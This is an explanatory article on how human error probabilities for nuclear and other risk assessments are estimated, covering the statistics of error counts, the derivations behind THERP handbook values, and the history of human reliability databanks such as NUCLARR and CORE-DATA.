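# Where human error probabilities come from: handbooks, databases, simulators and expert judgment, compared with AI test results

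## What is a human error probability, and how would one measure it?

A human error probability (HEP) is the chance that a person or crew will fail at a defined task when the task comes up. Engineers who model the risk of nuclear plants and other hazardous installations need HEPs for many possible failures, such as an operator misreading a meter, forgetting to reopen a valve after maintenance, or starting an emergency pump too late. Human reliability analysis (HRA) identifies the errors that matter to a system's safety and estimates how likely they are. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) traces the field to American work on weapons reliability in the 1950s. Analysts began applying it to nuclear power around 1970, and most HRA methods still serve that industry, though some now cover oil installations, air-traffic control and cars.

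### Where the number enters a risk model

Human error probabilities (HEPs) are inputs to a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that combines the probabilities of equipment and human failures to estimate how often accidents will happen. Much of the model consists of event trees. Each tree starts from something going wrong and branches wherever a system or a person can succeed or fail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a parachute jump as an example in its glossary of risk terms. If the main chute fails and then the reserve chute fails, that path through the tree is one accident sequence.

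In a reactor, some of the branches depend on what the operators do. After a small pipe break in a pressurized water reactor, for example, pumps start automatically and push water from a storage tank into the reactor. In many plants, the operators must switch the pumps over to the sump, the low point of the building where the leaked water collects, before the tank runs dry. Suppose, using invented round figures, that such a break happens once in 1,000 years of operation, that the pumps fail to start once in every 1,000 times they are needed, and that the crew fails to make the switch once in 100. The frequency of overheating because the pumps failed to start is then 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 1,000, or one per million years. The frequency of overheating because the crew missed the switch is 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 100, or ten per million years. The HEP is the 1 in 100, and the missed switch accounts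 for ten of the total of eleven per million years. If an analyst had estimated the HEP at 1 in 1,000, the total would have been two.

Real models spread the risk over many more sequences, so a single action usually contributes less. *Review of Findings for Human Error Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* cites an earlier survey of plant PRAs in which the switchover to the sump contributed 1 to 16% of the estimated core damage frequency in pressurized water reactors, with an average of 6%. In some instances, one human action was involved in as much as 40% of the estimated core damage frequency.

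At such a branch, the PRA contains a human failure event, which is the loss of a component, system or function because people did the wrong thing or did nothing. The event usually involves several smaller tasks. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the NRC, work through a case in which operators have to isolate the reactor's cooling circuit from the system that removes heat after shutdown. They fail if they do not restore signal power (HEP 0.01), do not restore control power (0.01), or leave both of two valves open. The HEP is 0.01 for the first valve and 0.5 for the second, and these are multiplied to give 0.005 because isolation fails only if both valves stay open. The three routes to failure add up to 0.025. The 0.5 makes sense as the conditional probability that the crew misses the second valve after missing the first, since whatever caused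 the first omission is probably still affecting them. If the two omissions were independent, with an HEP of 0.01 each, that route would contribute 0.0001 instead of 0.005.

### What counts as an error

Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, define a human error as an action outside the limits that the system can tolerate, without implying blame. If an operator answers an alarm in 2.3 seconds one day and 3.1 seconds the next, the second response is an error if the system needs an answer within 3 seconds, but not if it allows more time. An HEP therefore applies to a particular task with a particular limit, and changing the limit changes the HEP. Errors include leaving a step out, doing it wrongly, doing it in the wrong order or at the wrong time, and adding an unneeded act. Swain and Guttmann call this last kind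 the weak link of the method, because no analyst can foresee every unwanted act. A PRA therefore includes HEPs only for errors that someone anticipated.

Human error probabilities (HEPs) range from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 (certain failure). Boring puts skilled actions between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Kelly and Boring give the same range for average performance and reserve 1 in 10,000 or lower for exceptionally good performance. They say that hardware usually has much lower failure probabilities, and that regulated industries are tempted to push HEPs down to unrealistic values.

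A nominal HEP is the HEP for a task under ordinary conditions, before any adjustment for the particular situation. Performance influencing factors (performance shaping factors in older sources) are the conditions that raise or lower it, such as workload, time pressure, the quality of the procedures, the layout of the panel, and training. The context is the type of task together with the factors under which people do it.

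Context can affect the error rate more than the task itself, so a single error rate for a task can mean little. *Use of IDHEAS to Generalize Human Performance Data* (Xing and Chang, 2018) collects experiments that each measured one task under different conditions. Pilots missed a sign of icing 2.8% of the time when watching for it was their only task, and 21% of the time when they were also handling air-traffic messages. In another experiment, people carrying out sequences of steps had an error rate of 0.15 without interruption, 0.3 after a 2.8-second interruption and 0.45 after a 4.4-second one.

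### Errors divided by opportunities

Swain and Guttmann regard one kind of evidence as the most useful of all, a plain count:

HEP = number of errors of a given type / number of opportunities for that error

A human error probability is estimated by dividing the number of errors by the number of opportunities, meaning occasions on which the error could have occurred. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as one opportunity. Suppose a technician calibrates ten instruments in each of 50 rounds and makes two mistakes in total. The error rate is 2 in 500 per instrument, or 2 in 50 per round if the mistakes fell in different rounds. If both fell in the same round because the reference gauge was off, it is fairer to speak of one error in 50 rounds. Each of these rates is correct for some purpose, so an analyst who finds only "0.4%" in a table cannot tell which kind of rate it is.

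According to Xing and Chang, perfect data would require the same people to repeat the same task thousands of times in an identical context, with a clear definition of the ways to fail, and then to do the same in every other context. The binomial distribution, which describes the number of failures in independent trials with a constant chance of failure, explains why thousands of repetitions are needed.

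If a crew does a task n times without failing, the observed failure rate is zero, but the true probability of failure, p, may be higher. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, since any larger p would make n straight successes even less likely. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Thirty trials without a failure therefore give an upper bound on the HEP of about 1 in 10. A bound of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such trials, and 1 in 100,000, the bottom of the usual range for HEPs, takes about 300,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a bound of 1 in 1,000 would then take about 4,700 trials.

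A task with a true HEP of 1 in 1,000 has only a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. For an even chance, the true HEP has to be about 1 in 4,300. Anyone planning such a test therefore needs either a task whose true HEP is well below the claimed figure or many more trials.

When there are a few errors, the count gives an interval with two ends. Three errors in 1,000 trials make an observed rate of 0.3%. The lower end of the 95% interval is the HEP at which three or more errors would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the HEP at which three or fewer would. They come to about 0.06% and 0.9%, a factor of 14 apart. Xing and Chang list three rates from nuclear plant maintenance that show how this works with the data people actually have. If their fractions are read as raw counts, the same calculation gives the following:

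| Task | Errors / opportunities | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving fuel assemblies with the handling machine | 1 / 7 | 14% | 0.4% to 58% |
| Removing a ground connection from a switchgear cabinet | 1 / 48 | 2.1% | 0.05% to 11% |
| Reassembling component elements | 1 / 888 | 0.11% | 0.003% to 0.6% |

The data for moving fuel are compatible with an error rate anywhere from one in 270 attempts to one in two. Even where there were 888 opportunities, the upper end of the range is about 200 times the lower end, because the width depends mainly on the number of errors, and there was only one.

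Risk models usually express this kind of uncertainty with an error factor. For a lognormal distribution (a skewed curve), this is the 95th percentile divided by the median, or equally the median divided by the 5th percentile. In Kelly and Boring's example, a median HEP of 0.001 with an error factor of 5 gives a 5th percentile of 0.0002 and a 95th percentile of 0.005. Xing and Chang instead use the term for the ratio of the error rate in bad conditions to the rate in normal ones.

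### Why such counts are rare

Some tasks almost never come up. At the invented rate used above, one pipe break per 1,000 reactor-years, crews across the world's 400 or so power reactors would have to switch over to the sump once every two and a half years, and 3,000 occasions would take about 7,500 years. A simulator can produce the emergency on demand, but 3,000 one-hour runs would take 3,000 hours of crew time for one task in one context.

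The number of possible contexts grows quickly with the number of factors. According to Boring, HRA methods use between one and 50 performance influencing factors, and one set of guidelines names 15 as the minimum to consider. Fifteen factors with only two settings each, good and bad, make 32,768 combinations. No one needs to test them all, because many will never occur and many others will hardly differ, but deciding which to skip requires a judgment about how the factors work.

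Pooling contexts gives a bigger denominator, but it can also hide large differences between them. Suppose people fail 1% of the time when calm and 20% when rushed, and a record covers 900 calm occasions and 100 rushed ones. The pooled error rate will be about 2.9%, which describes neither situation. An analyst who used it for an emergency, when people are rushed, would greatly underestimate the chance of error.

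The binomial formula also assumes that trials are independent, but trials with people rarely are. A crew that repeats an exercise learns it or gets bored. If ten crews do 300 runs each, the 3,000 runs cover only ten crews, so the 3/n bound with n = 3,000 is too optimistic about an eleventh crew.

Even the numerator, the number of errors, is unreliable. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a spilled cup of coffee. Spilling it on the floor is the same error as spilling it on the control board, but nothing happens. Records that start from damage or an official report miss errors like this, as well as mistakes that people catch themselves. Other records count errors but not the opportunities to make them. In one analysis that Xing and Chang cite, 44% of aircraft maintenance errors were installation errors. This figure is useful to a maintenance manager, but it can't serve as an HEP because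 the data did not include how many installations the mechanics had done.

Where occurrences are sparse, the NRC's glossary recommends Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior estimate and revises it as observations come in. This method gives an estimate even when there are no data, but it does not make the data any stronger. For example, if the prior is worth one error in 100 trials (technically a beta distribution with a mean of 0.01) and 50 real trials produce no errors, the estimate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 150, but two thirds of the evidence behind it still comes from the prior.

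### Where the numbers come from instead

Because ideal counts hardly exist for the tasks that matter most, analysts use several substitutes. The best known is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), the method in Swain and Guttmann's handbook, which has tables of HEPs for small tasks such as reading a meter or setting a valve. Databanks collect error rates from many studies, and the NRC's IDHEAS-DATA, for example, takes them from both nuclear and non-nuclear work. Incident reports describe errors in running plants but seldom the number of opportunities for error, so an early NRC scheme for deriving HEPs from them had a separate worksheet for estimating the denominator. Training simulators can supply both errors and opportunities. *SACADA Data for HEP Estimates* (Chang and Franklin, 2018) describes software that records how operators perform in their regular training, and HuREX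 is a Korean counterpart. Experiments at Halden in Norway put crews through the same scripted emergencies so that researchers could compare the failures with the predictions of HRA methods. Where no records exist, analysts can use expert elicitation, a structured way of obtaining probabilities from specialists, and the NRC has evaluated techniques for turning such judgments into HEPs with uncertainty bounds. Tests of AI systems also yield failures over trials, and a run can cost so little that several thousand are feasible.

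## What are the numbers in the THERP handbook based on?

The tables in the THERP handbook mix measured error rates, rates that Alan Swain and his co-author Henry Guttmann adapted from other kinds of work, and estimates based only on judgment. Swain presented THERP at a Human Factors Society symposium in November 1962. He worked at Sandia Corporation, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, where engineers wanted to know how much human error would reduce the reliability of nuclear weapons. Half a century later, Boring still considered THERP the most widely used method of human reliability analysis.

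### From weapons to reactors

Swain (1963), in *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis*, sets out five steps. The analyst defines the system failure of interest, lists the human operations that could contribute to it, predicts an error rate for each, works out how the errors affect the system, and recommends changes. The analyst repeats the cycle until the remaining effect of human error is acceptable.

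Predicting the error rates was the difficult step. One source was the Data Store of the American Institute for Research (AIR), in which J. W. Altman and his colleagues divided actions into small features and gave each one a probability of not causing an error. This probability is 0.9994 for a label with three digits, 0.9999 for clear wording, and 0.9994 for print an eighth of an inch high. The product is 0.9987, so reading such a label adds about 0.0013 to the error rate of the action. Altman's group derived these figures from many experiments by multiplying the experimental error rates by about 0.008 to allow for the difference between laboratory and field conditions. An error rate of 10% in the laboratory became 0.08%.

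Swain agreed that error rates in real operations are often at least a hundred times lower than in university experiments, because experimenters deliberately make tasks hard to get enough errors for their statistics. He also wrote that nobody had done nearly enough to validate predictions from the Data Store, and he called the prediction of human behavior "an art as well as a science". He reported that predictions by Sandia's two human-factors specialists differed by no more than about 30%, but two colleagues using the same data and rules of thumb can agree closely and both be wrong.

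During the 1960s Swain and his colleagues also collected their own figures, mainly to support the reliability of weapons assembly. Sandia combined them in a single card file, the Sandia Human Error Rate Bank (SHERB), so that an analyst could find a number quickly (Rigby, 1967). Rigby calls the contents estimates of human error, a category that can include more than counts of errors over opportunities.

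The move to reactors began in 1969, when Swain discussed the idea with Jens Rasmussen of the Risø laboratory in Denmark. Swain then supplied human error estimates for WASH-1400, the 1975 study of accident risk in US commercial reactors. Work on a full handbook followed. *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1978) reported that Swain and Guttmann were about halfway through, and outlined a companion volume that would present the unmodified data, including SHERB, next to the derived values. The NRC issued the draft handbook in October 1980 "for interim use and comment" and the final edition in 1983. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) explained how to apply the handbook's methods.

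The handbook values in this section come from the 1980 draft, except for those from WASH-1400. An analyst building a risk model should use the current figures in the 1983 edition.

### How an analyst uses a table entry

Each entry in the draft has a short description of a task, an HEP, and a lower and upper bound:

| Task in the 1980 draft | HEP | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Misread a digital readout | 0.001 | 0.0005 to 0.005 |
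| Misread a pointer meter | 0.003 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Pick the wrong control from identical ones that differ only in their labels | 0.003 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Misread a graph | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.05 |
| Miss an error while checking someone's work against a written procedure | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| Fail at a task under extremely high stress | 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.75 |

Swain and Guttmann intended the bounds to mark the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, but they said the bounds reflected their judgment and found it hard to attach an exact probability to them. The HEP is the probability that a person makes the error, whether or not anyone corrects it. Swain and Guttmann's example is a driver who tries to insert the car key upside down once in 100 attempts. If the driver starts the car three times a day, this will happen about once a month, and the driver will correct it every time.

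Suppose a reactor has just shut down unexpectedly and an operator has to read a pointer meter. The analyst starts from a human error probability (HEP) of 0.003. The draft classes such shutdowns as moderately high stress, which doubles the HEP if the operator is following a procedure step by step and multiplies it by five if the operator must continually interact with the plant's indications. The HEP becomes 0.006 or 0.015, and the bounds change by the same factor. The HEP doubles again if the operator has held the job for less than six months.

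Next the analyst adjusts the error probability for the presence of other people. The draft allows the analyst to assume that the shift supervisor is present after five minutes, and it treats the supervisor's chance of making the same error as partly dependent on the operator's. THERP has five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. For an HEP of p, the chance that the second person also fails is (1 + 6p)/7 at moderate dependence and (1 + p)/2 at high dependence. With p = 0.015 these are about 0.16 and 0.51, so the chance that both people misread the meter is 0.0023 or 0.0076. If their errors were independent, it would be 0.0002. Swain and Guttmann recommend moderate to high dependence here, and the analyst's choice within that range can change the result by about a factor of three.

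### The evidence behind the tables

Swain and Guttmann ranked their sources by how closely the work resembled running a nuclear plant, and acknowledged that the more relevant sources generally had less data. They found hardly any recorded HEPs for the plants themselves. WASH-1400 had used some figures from the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, but no American program collected error rates systematically, and event reports did not give the number of opportunities for error.

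Simulators provided little more data. Utilities used them almost exclusively to train and recertify operators, although the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US utilities' research body, planned to gather error data during training. Swain and Guttmann expected such data to be very valuable. In his 1978 outline, Swain had also listed simulator studies that could verify the handbook's models, so he knew then that the models still needed checking.

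Chemical plants and refineries provided more data. Their operators do work very similar to that of reactor operators, and Swain and Guttmann used published data on them extensively, sometimes changing a value where the details of the task differed.

Many other numbers came from the weapons industry and the armed forces. Errors in radar maintenance helped set values for maintenance in nuclear plants, and errors in weapons measurement helped set values for calibration. The HEP of 0.01 for joining a connector badly comes from years of weapons assembly records. Swain and Guttmann also let no lower bound in the handbook fall below 0.00005, a limit they based on the lowest error rate in weapons production, for acts as small as leaving a component off a circuit board. To use any of these rates for a reactor, they had to judge that the two jobs were psychologically similar.

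Field studies covered real workers doing real tasks, and some of the results applied directly. But people who know they are part of an experiment tend to work differently. Data from ordinary observation are less affected by this but are harder to get and less complete.

The numbers from university experiments were the most precise and the least relevant. Experimenters can control every condition, but they count only a narrow range of answers as correct. Swain and Guttmann therefore preferred to take ratios from the experiments rather than the error rates themselves. In one experiment, for example, people checking whether a meter was within limits made more than twice as many errors when the limits were not marked on the dial. That ratio may hold in a control room even if both error rates are far too high.

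The remaining source was expert opinion, which affected every estimate because somebody had to decide how much to adjust each borrowed number. Swain and Guttmann distinguish formal methods, in which up to ten judges fill in standard forms for statistical analysis, from informal ones, in which two or three people who know the task well pool their views. They used informal methods because such people knew the tasks better and were easy to reach. In many instances, judgment was the only source of an estimate. For many values for valve work, they started from an HEP of 0.003 for leaving out a step, which has some basis in inspection records and field studies, and raised or lowered it according to their judgment of the conditions. After observing several industrial settings, they put the chance that a worker uses a checklist properly at one half, which some reviewers of the draft thought was too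 optimistic.

Swain and Guttmann had too few cases to estimate a probability for errors of judgment, in which an operator reads every instrument correctly but still decides on the wrong action. They hoped that the bounds on other tasks were wide enough to include an occasional error of this kind.

Swain and Guttmann also wrote that they had tried to err on the side of pessimism and fully expected readers to find inaccuracies. Pessimistic values are prudent in a safety case, but they can mislead when comparing risks, because if some HEPs are more inflated than others, a plant may spend its money on the wrong problem. They claimed only that their values were good enough for comparing arrangements of equipment, procedures and practices within a plant, and for rough comparisons between plants.

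### A routine value: misreading a meter

To derive the HEP for reading a pointer meter, Swain and Guttmann started from a 1958 experiment by Murrell and colleagues, in which British naval chief petty officers read standard power meters aloud from various distances. Swain and Guttmann used the results at 30 inches, which they considered typical of a control room. At that distance, the officers made 60 errors in 2,520 readings, a rate of 0.024. A reading counted as an error if it was off by more than one digit in the last place, so for a true value of 148, both 147 and 149 were acceptable.

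Operators rarely need that much accuracy, since the meter itself is usually accurate only to about 3% of full scale. Murrell's report did not include the sizes of the errors, so Swain and Guttmann could not use it to calculate how much the error rate would fall with a wider tolerance. They turned to a 1970 experiment by Guttmann and Finley, in which people estimated positions between scale marks. Errors fell by more than a factor of ten when the tolerance doubled from one tenth to two tenths of a scale division. Assuming that naval officers reading power meters would improve by the same factor, Swain and Guttmann divided 0.024 by ten and got 0.0024. They raised this to 0.003 to allow for people who read from farther away than 30 inches.

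The measured error rate is solid, with a 95% interval of about 1.8% to 3% based on 60 errors, if the readings were independent. The division by ten rests on a comparison between two different tasks and affects the result far more than the sampling error does. The final rounding is small, but it gives 0.003, the value WASH-1400 had already used for a "general human error of commission". The handbook's calculation therefore works more as a check on an existing number than as its source.

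Several other entries have similar histories:

| Entry | Starting evidence | Adjustment | HEP in the 1980 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread a digital readout | 4 errors in 800 readings of digital clocks (0.005) | Lowered because the experiment included memory and writing errors and people were in a hurry | 0.001 |
| Write down a reading wrongly | Machinists copying six-digit numbers (0.004) | Less 0.001 for misreading, then lowered because plant staff can recheck | 0.001 |
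| Pick the wrong control from identical ones | AIR Data Store (0.002) | Raised because controls in plants are hard to relate to their functions | 0.003 |
| Misjudge whether a meter without limit marks is in range | AIR Data Store (0.001), doubled because there are no marks | Raised because plant conditions are less orderly | 0.003 |

The readout entry has the weakest support of the four. Four errors in 800 trials are compatible with a true rate between about 0.14% and 1.3%, and the handbook's 0.1% is just below that range. The 0.1% may still be right, because the experiment measured more than reading, but the authors only estimated how much the rest added to the error rate. The entry for writing down a reading uses the same 0.1% as an input, so any mistake in the readout value would affect it too.

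The adjustments also ran in opposite directions. Values taken directly from experiments fell by a factor of four to eight, while values from the Data Store, which Altman's group had already cut by a factor of more than a hundred, rose. All of them ended between 0.001 and 0.003. The derivations don't show whether this is because simple control-room tasks really do have similar error rates or because experienced analysts began with a firm idea of what a sensible answer looked like.

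### The value for extreme stress

The draft gives a single HEP of 0.25 for all tasks under extremely high stress, regardless of the operator's experience. Its example is a large loss-of-coolant accident, in which a big pipe breaks and the reactor loses its cooling water. No plant had ever had such an accident, so Swain and Guttmann used two bodies of military research.

In 1953 Ronan interviewed crews of the B-50, a four-engined propeller aircraft, who had survived emergencies in flight. He promised them confidentiality and asked them to describe actions that had made a significant difference, good or bad. The 153 aircraft commanders, who averaged 2,971 flying hours, described 2,450 such actions. About 15% of these (360) had failed to improve the situation or had made it worse.

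Swain and Guttmann acknowledge that 15% is not an HEP by their own definition, because the denominator is the number of actions people reported, not the number of opportunities for error. Correct but unremarkable actions probably went unreported, which would make the figure too high. Commanders who made fatal mistakes could not give interviews, which would make it too low, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

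In the early 1960s, Berkun and colleagues staged emergencies that soldiers believed were real. In one study, 20 soldiers filled in forms aboard an aircraft that seemed about to crash-land in the ocean. Five saw through the deception. The other 15 had an error rate of 59% on the second form, against 37% for a group on an uneventful flight. In other studies, a soldier had to repair a radio to call for help. When the threat was a forest fire or nuclear radiation, the soldiers did not do significantly worse than the controls. When artillery shells seemed to be landing closer and closer, eight of 24 panicked and fled, and the error rate was 59.5%, compared with 39.5% for soldiers who did the same repair in safety.

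Swain first extended these military results to reactors for WASH-1400. Plant operators practise emergencies less than Air Force crews do but are better trained for their work than raw recruits, so their HEP should fall between Ronan's 0.15 and 0.33, the chance of "(completely) inadequate behavior" in the artillery study. Swain and Guttmann settled on 0.25, close to the middle. They assumed that a large pipe break would feel about as stressful as the military emergencies, but noted that it might be less so.

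The upper limit is open to question. It is the share of soldiers who ran away, a third, but Swain and Guttmann report an error rate of 59.5% for the whole group. If they had used that rate, the same argument would have allowed any value between 0.15 and about 0.6. The radio repair was also hard in itself, since soldiers in no danger failed 39.5% of the time. An HEP for a simple, well-rehearsed action in a control room might be much lower. Swain and Guttmann accept this elsewhere in the draft, where they put the HEP for one well-rehearsed emergency sequence at essentially zero once the operators have made the right decision.

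The bounds are based on even less evidence. The lower bound, 0.03, is ten times the general HEP of 0.003, because Swain and Guttmann judged that extreme stress would raise errors about tenfold. The upper bound, 0.75, is a judgment without further derivation. Swain and Guttmann acknowledged this: "Until better data are collected, this kind of rationale is all we have." They could find no objective data for moderately high stress, so the factors of two and five in the meter example are also judgments.

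WASH-1400 also varied the HEP with time after a large pipe break, from 0.9 at five minutes to 0.1 at 30 minutes and 0.01 after several hours. Swain and Guttmann kept this curve in the 1980 draft but called it speculative, and complained that some people had applied it to small leaks, where crews usually have time to think.

The curve affected the estimate for the switch to the sump described in the previous section. WASH-1400 assumed that crews would make the switch about 30 minutes after a large break, with an HEP of 0.1 for each of the three qualified people in the room. It multiplied the three HEPs to get 0.001, as if the people's errors were independent. By 1980 Swain and Guttmann thought this might have been too optimistic. If the second person has moderate dependence on the first and the third has high dependence, the draft's table gives 0.1 × 0.23 × 0.55, or about 0.013, roughly 13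 times higher. However, they reported that redoing the full analysis under their new rules gave essentially the same end result.

### What has lasted and what has aged

Boring traces the standard parts of later HRA to THERP: breaking a job into tasks, starting from a nominal HEP, adjusting it for performance influencing factors and for dependence, and giving credit for recovery. SPAR-H, a simplified method that analysts use for US plants, descends directly from THERP.

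In *Is THERP Still Relevant after 60 Years*, Julius (2022), a practitioner at the consultancy Jensen Hughes, argued that THERP still works well for many scenarios in operating plants, particularly for carrying out actions once the crew has decided what to do. He listed among its strengths that the HEPs rest on empirical data and do not depend on context. The derivations above support the claim about data only in part. Because the base values do not change with context, the adjustment factors must account for all of its effects, and the stress factors in the 1980 draft came from judgment.

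Julius lists many weaknesses in THERP. It lacks a model of how operators think, and its curve relating time to failure is, in his words, "wildly speculative", as the handbook itself acknowledges. Analysts find stress difficult to measure and to relate to the factors in other methods. The result can also depend on how finely the analyst divides a job into steps. THERP has no data for some jobs that risk models now include, such as installing drain plugs, or for conditions after an earthquake or a flood.

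Boring's abstract for the same anniversary, *The Diamond Anniversary of THERP*, adds that cognition, teamwork and decision making are largely absent from the method, that it does not adequately model tasks outside the control room, and that it has no process for extending the base method. Ten years earlier, he had pointed out that the handbook does discuss cognition and context and that later methods built on those discussions. The two views are compatible because a handbook can discuss decision making at length without giving an HEP for it, and the 1980 draft gives none.

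THERP's age shows most clearly in digital control rooms. The draft's display tables cover pointer meters, chart recorders, indicator lamps and lit alarm panels, and their digital entries are for numerical readouts. Boring notes that THERP predates both digital control rooms and the spread of automation. Julius asks for new data on modern interfaces and for an assessment of whether the method can handle automation and computer-based procedures. The draft's HEP for digital readouts is based on an experiment in reading clocks, which recorded four errors in 800 trials, but an operator at a modern workstation may have to find the right screen before reading anything.

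## What happened to the human error databanks?

Since 1962, several groups have built databanks of human error probabilities (HEPs) for any analyst to use, but all have been small, patchy or awkward to apply. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) studied the problem in the 1990s, and its *Collection and classification of human reliability data* (1998) reports general agreement among reliability engineers that there is no "truly believable, comprehensive compendium" of such data.

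### The AIR Data Store

The earliest databank was the AIR Data Store, which Swain drew on at Sandia. Munger and colleagues developed it in 1962 (Hojjati-Emami, 2019, *Human Reliability Data Banks*). Its entries described design features of equipment and gave estimates of performance time and reliability, so an engineer could estimate the reliability of a panel that existed only on a drawing. But design features, such as the height of the letters on a label, are the same in normal running and in an emergency, so the store left out much of what changes an operator's error rate.

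Altman's group had scaled the reliabilities from laboratory results, so they were not counts either. Other work of the period did count errors. Hojjati-Emami describes a 1962 study in which Rook examined about 23,000 defects in the production of nuclear components and traced about 82% of them to people. That is nearly 19,000 human errors, but an HEP can't be calculated from them without a count of operations.

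The Data Store survived mainly in other people's work. Swain and Guttmann used it as the starting point for two entries in their 1980 draft, and in 1998 the IAEA still listed Altman's classification among those worth reviewing.

### NUCLARR

The NRC published a review of existing human reliability databanks in 1982 and later a specification for a new one. The Idaho National Engineering Laboratory then built it for the NRC as the Nuclear Computerized Library for Assessing Reactor Reliability (NUCLARR). *Guide to Operations* (Gilmore, Gentillon and colleagues, 1988) explains how to run it. NUCLARR ran on an ordinary IBM personal computer and stored hardware failure rates as well as HEPs, so an analyst could get both inputs for a risk model from one place.

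By December 1990 it held 1,212 HEP records. Reece, Gertman and colleagues, in *Nuclear Computerized Library for Assessing Reactor Reliability (NUCLARR)*, explain how the laboratory sorted them. Tasks that change the state of a whole plant system went into 12 matrices, according to the reactor's vendor and the duty area of the staff. Tasks that change the state of one component went into three matrices, and single actions on one control or display into one. An invented record shows how the parts fit together:

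| Part of a record | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Level | System, component, or single control or display | Single display |
| Task statement | What the person has to do | Read a pointer meter |
| Equipment and human action | Together they put the record in a cell of the matrix | Meter; read |
| Failure mode | Omission (leaving the act out) or commission (doing it wrongly) | Commission |
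| Data type | Whether the HEP takes account of recovery from the error | Recovery not considered |
| Errors and opportunities | The count behind the HEP | 3 in 1,000 |
| HEP and confidence bounds | The estimate and its range | 0.003 (0.0008 to 0.008) |
| Source | The document that supplied the data | A simulator study |

Many sources did not supply counts of errors and opportunities. If a source gave only an HEP with bounds, the system calculated the counts that would have produced them. For example, the THERP draft gives an HEP of 0.003 for misreading a pointer meter, with bounds of 0.001 and 0.01. By binomial arithmetic, about three errors in 1,000 readings would give nearly the same range. But nobody observed those 1,000 readings, because the HEP is an adjusted figure from a naval experiment. The calculated counts are convenient for a computer, but they contain no more evidence than the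 original estimate.

NUCLARR also averaged its records. It first combined records with the same task statement, then records for all tasks involving one kind of equipment and one kind of action, and finally records from all the cells in a wider group of equipment. It kept omissions apart from commissions, and HEPs that allowed for recovery apart from those that did not, so each step could produce up to four averages. Reece and colleagues recommended using the averages when no original record fitted the analyst's task, when a rough screening value was enough, or when many records applied. The averaging did not separate rushed conditions from calm ones, so it could hide a difference like the one in the earlier example of 1% and 20%.

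With only 1,212 records, finer sorting would hardly have been possible. If the records were spread evenly over 16 matrices and four kinds of HEP, each combination would have about 19, and those would be divided among the matrix's many cells.

Quality control took place mostly before data entered the databank. Staff at a clearinghouse in Idaho looked for sources and screened them, and a panel of outside experts in plant operations, human reliability and risk assessment judged whether each source was suitable. Analysts could use the confidence bounds to judge the strength of an individual number.

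In 1998 the IAEA still named NUCLARR among the databases that a new collection might absorb. By 2006 David Gertman, who had helped build NUCLARR, was working on another database. Boring, Gertman and colleagues (2006) argued in *A Taxonomy and Database for Capturing Human Reliability and Human Performance Data* that earlier databases had concentrated on analyses of incidents at nuclear plants, and they wanted one that would also serve designers.

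### Sellafield and CORE-DATA

In Britain the work began with a company's records. Kirwan, Martin and colleagues (1990), in *Human Error Data Collection and Data Generation*, built a small database from incidents at Sellafield, the nuclear site that British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) operated. They could do this because BNFL's reporting system recorded the performance influencing factors behind each incident, which they said few systems did. They wanted a modern databank to describe each error by these factors as well as its task, and perhaps also by its psychological mechanism, such as a memory lapse. They used their data in a method for assessing human reliability that relied on the same factors.

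The larger British bank was CORE-DATA. *Human reliability data requirements* (Taylor-Adams and Kirwan, 1995) described it while the University of Birmingham was still developing it, and included a selection of real data points from the research. CORE-DATA's classification followed the direction set by the Sellafield work. The IAEA lists CORE-DATA among the available schemes for both influencing factors and psychological mechanisms.

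CORE-DATA later supplied evidence for air-traffic control. *Human error data collection* (Kirwan, Gibson and Hickling, 2008) treated gathering error data as the first step towards a reliability assessment method for that industry. Gibson and Kirwan then described the method, Controller Action Reliability Assessment (CARA), in *Application of the CARA HRA Tool to Air Traffic Management Safety Cases*. They were developing it for EUROCONTROL, the European air-traffic organization. An analyst using CARA picks the generic task closest to the real one, takes its HEP, and multiplies it to account for bad conditions. For example, the HEP for searching a radar display with confusable information is 0.005, and time pressure can multiply an HEP by at most 11. An analyst who judges the pressure to be at 40% of its full effect multiplies by 1 + 0.4 × (11 − 1), or 5, and gets 0.025.

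To set the generic HEPs, Gibson and Kirwan searched CORE-DATA and the research literature on air-traffic control, added simulation results, and used expert judgment where necessary. When several studies covered a task, they took the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms. For example, HEPs of 0.001 and 0.1 give 0.01, while an ordinary average would give about 0.05. They calculated the uncertainty bounds from the spread of the studies, so a study of 50 trials counts as much as one of 5,000. A study with no errors cannot be included without adjustment, because zero has no logarithm.

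The data supported values for only nine of the 13 generic HEPs in CARA, and two of those nine have no uncertainty bounds. The other four are placeholders for everyday controller tasks: spotting a routine conflict between aircraft, solving a conflict of some complexity, planning aircraft in and out of a sector, and managing routine traffic. The multipliers have weaker support than the generic HEPs because Gibson and Kirwan took them from older methods such as SPAR-H. Gibson and Kirwan said they hoped to check the multipliers later against incident data.

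CARA was still under review at EUROCONTROL when Gibson and Kirwan wrote, although they had tried it on three safety cases and produced 27 human error probabilities. In the one case with a direct comparison, its values were generally within a factor of ten of those from HEART, the older method whose formula it uses. Gibson and Kirwan claim only that the two methods converge, and both methods could be wrong in the same direction.

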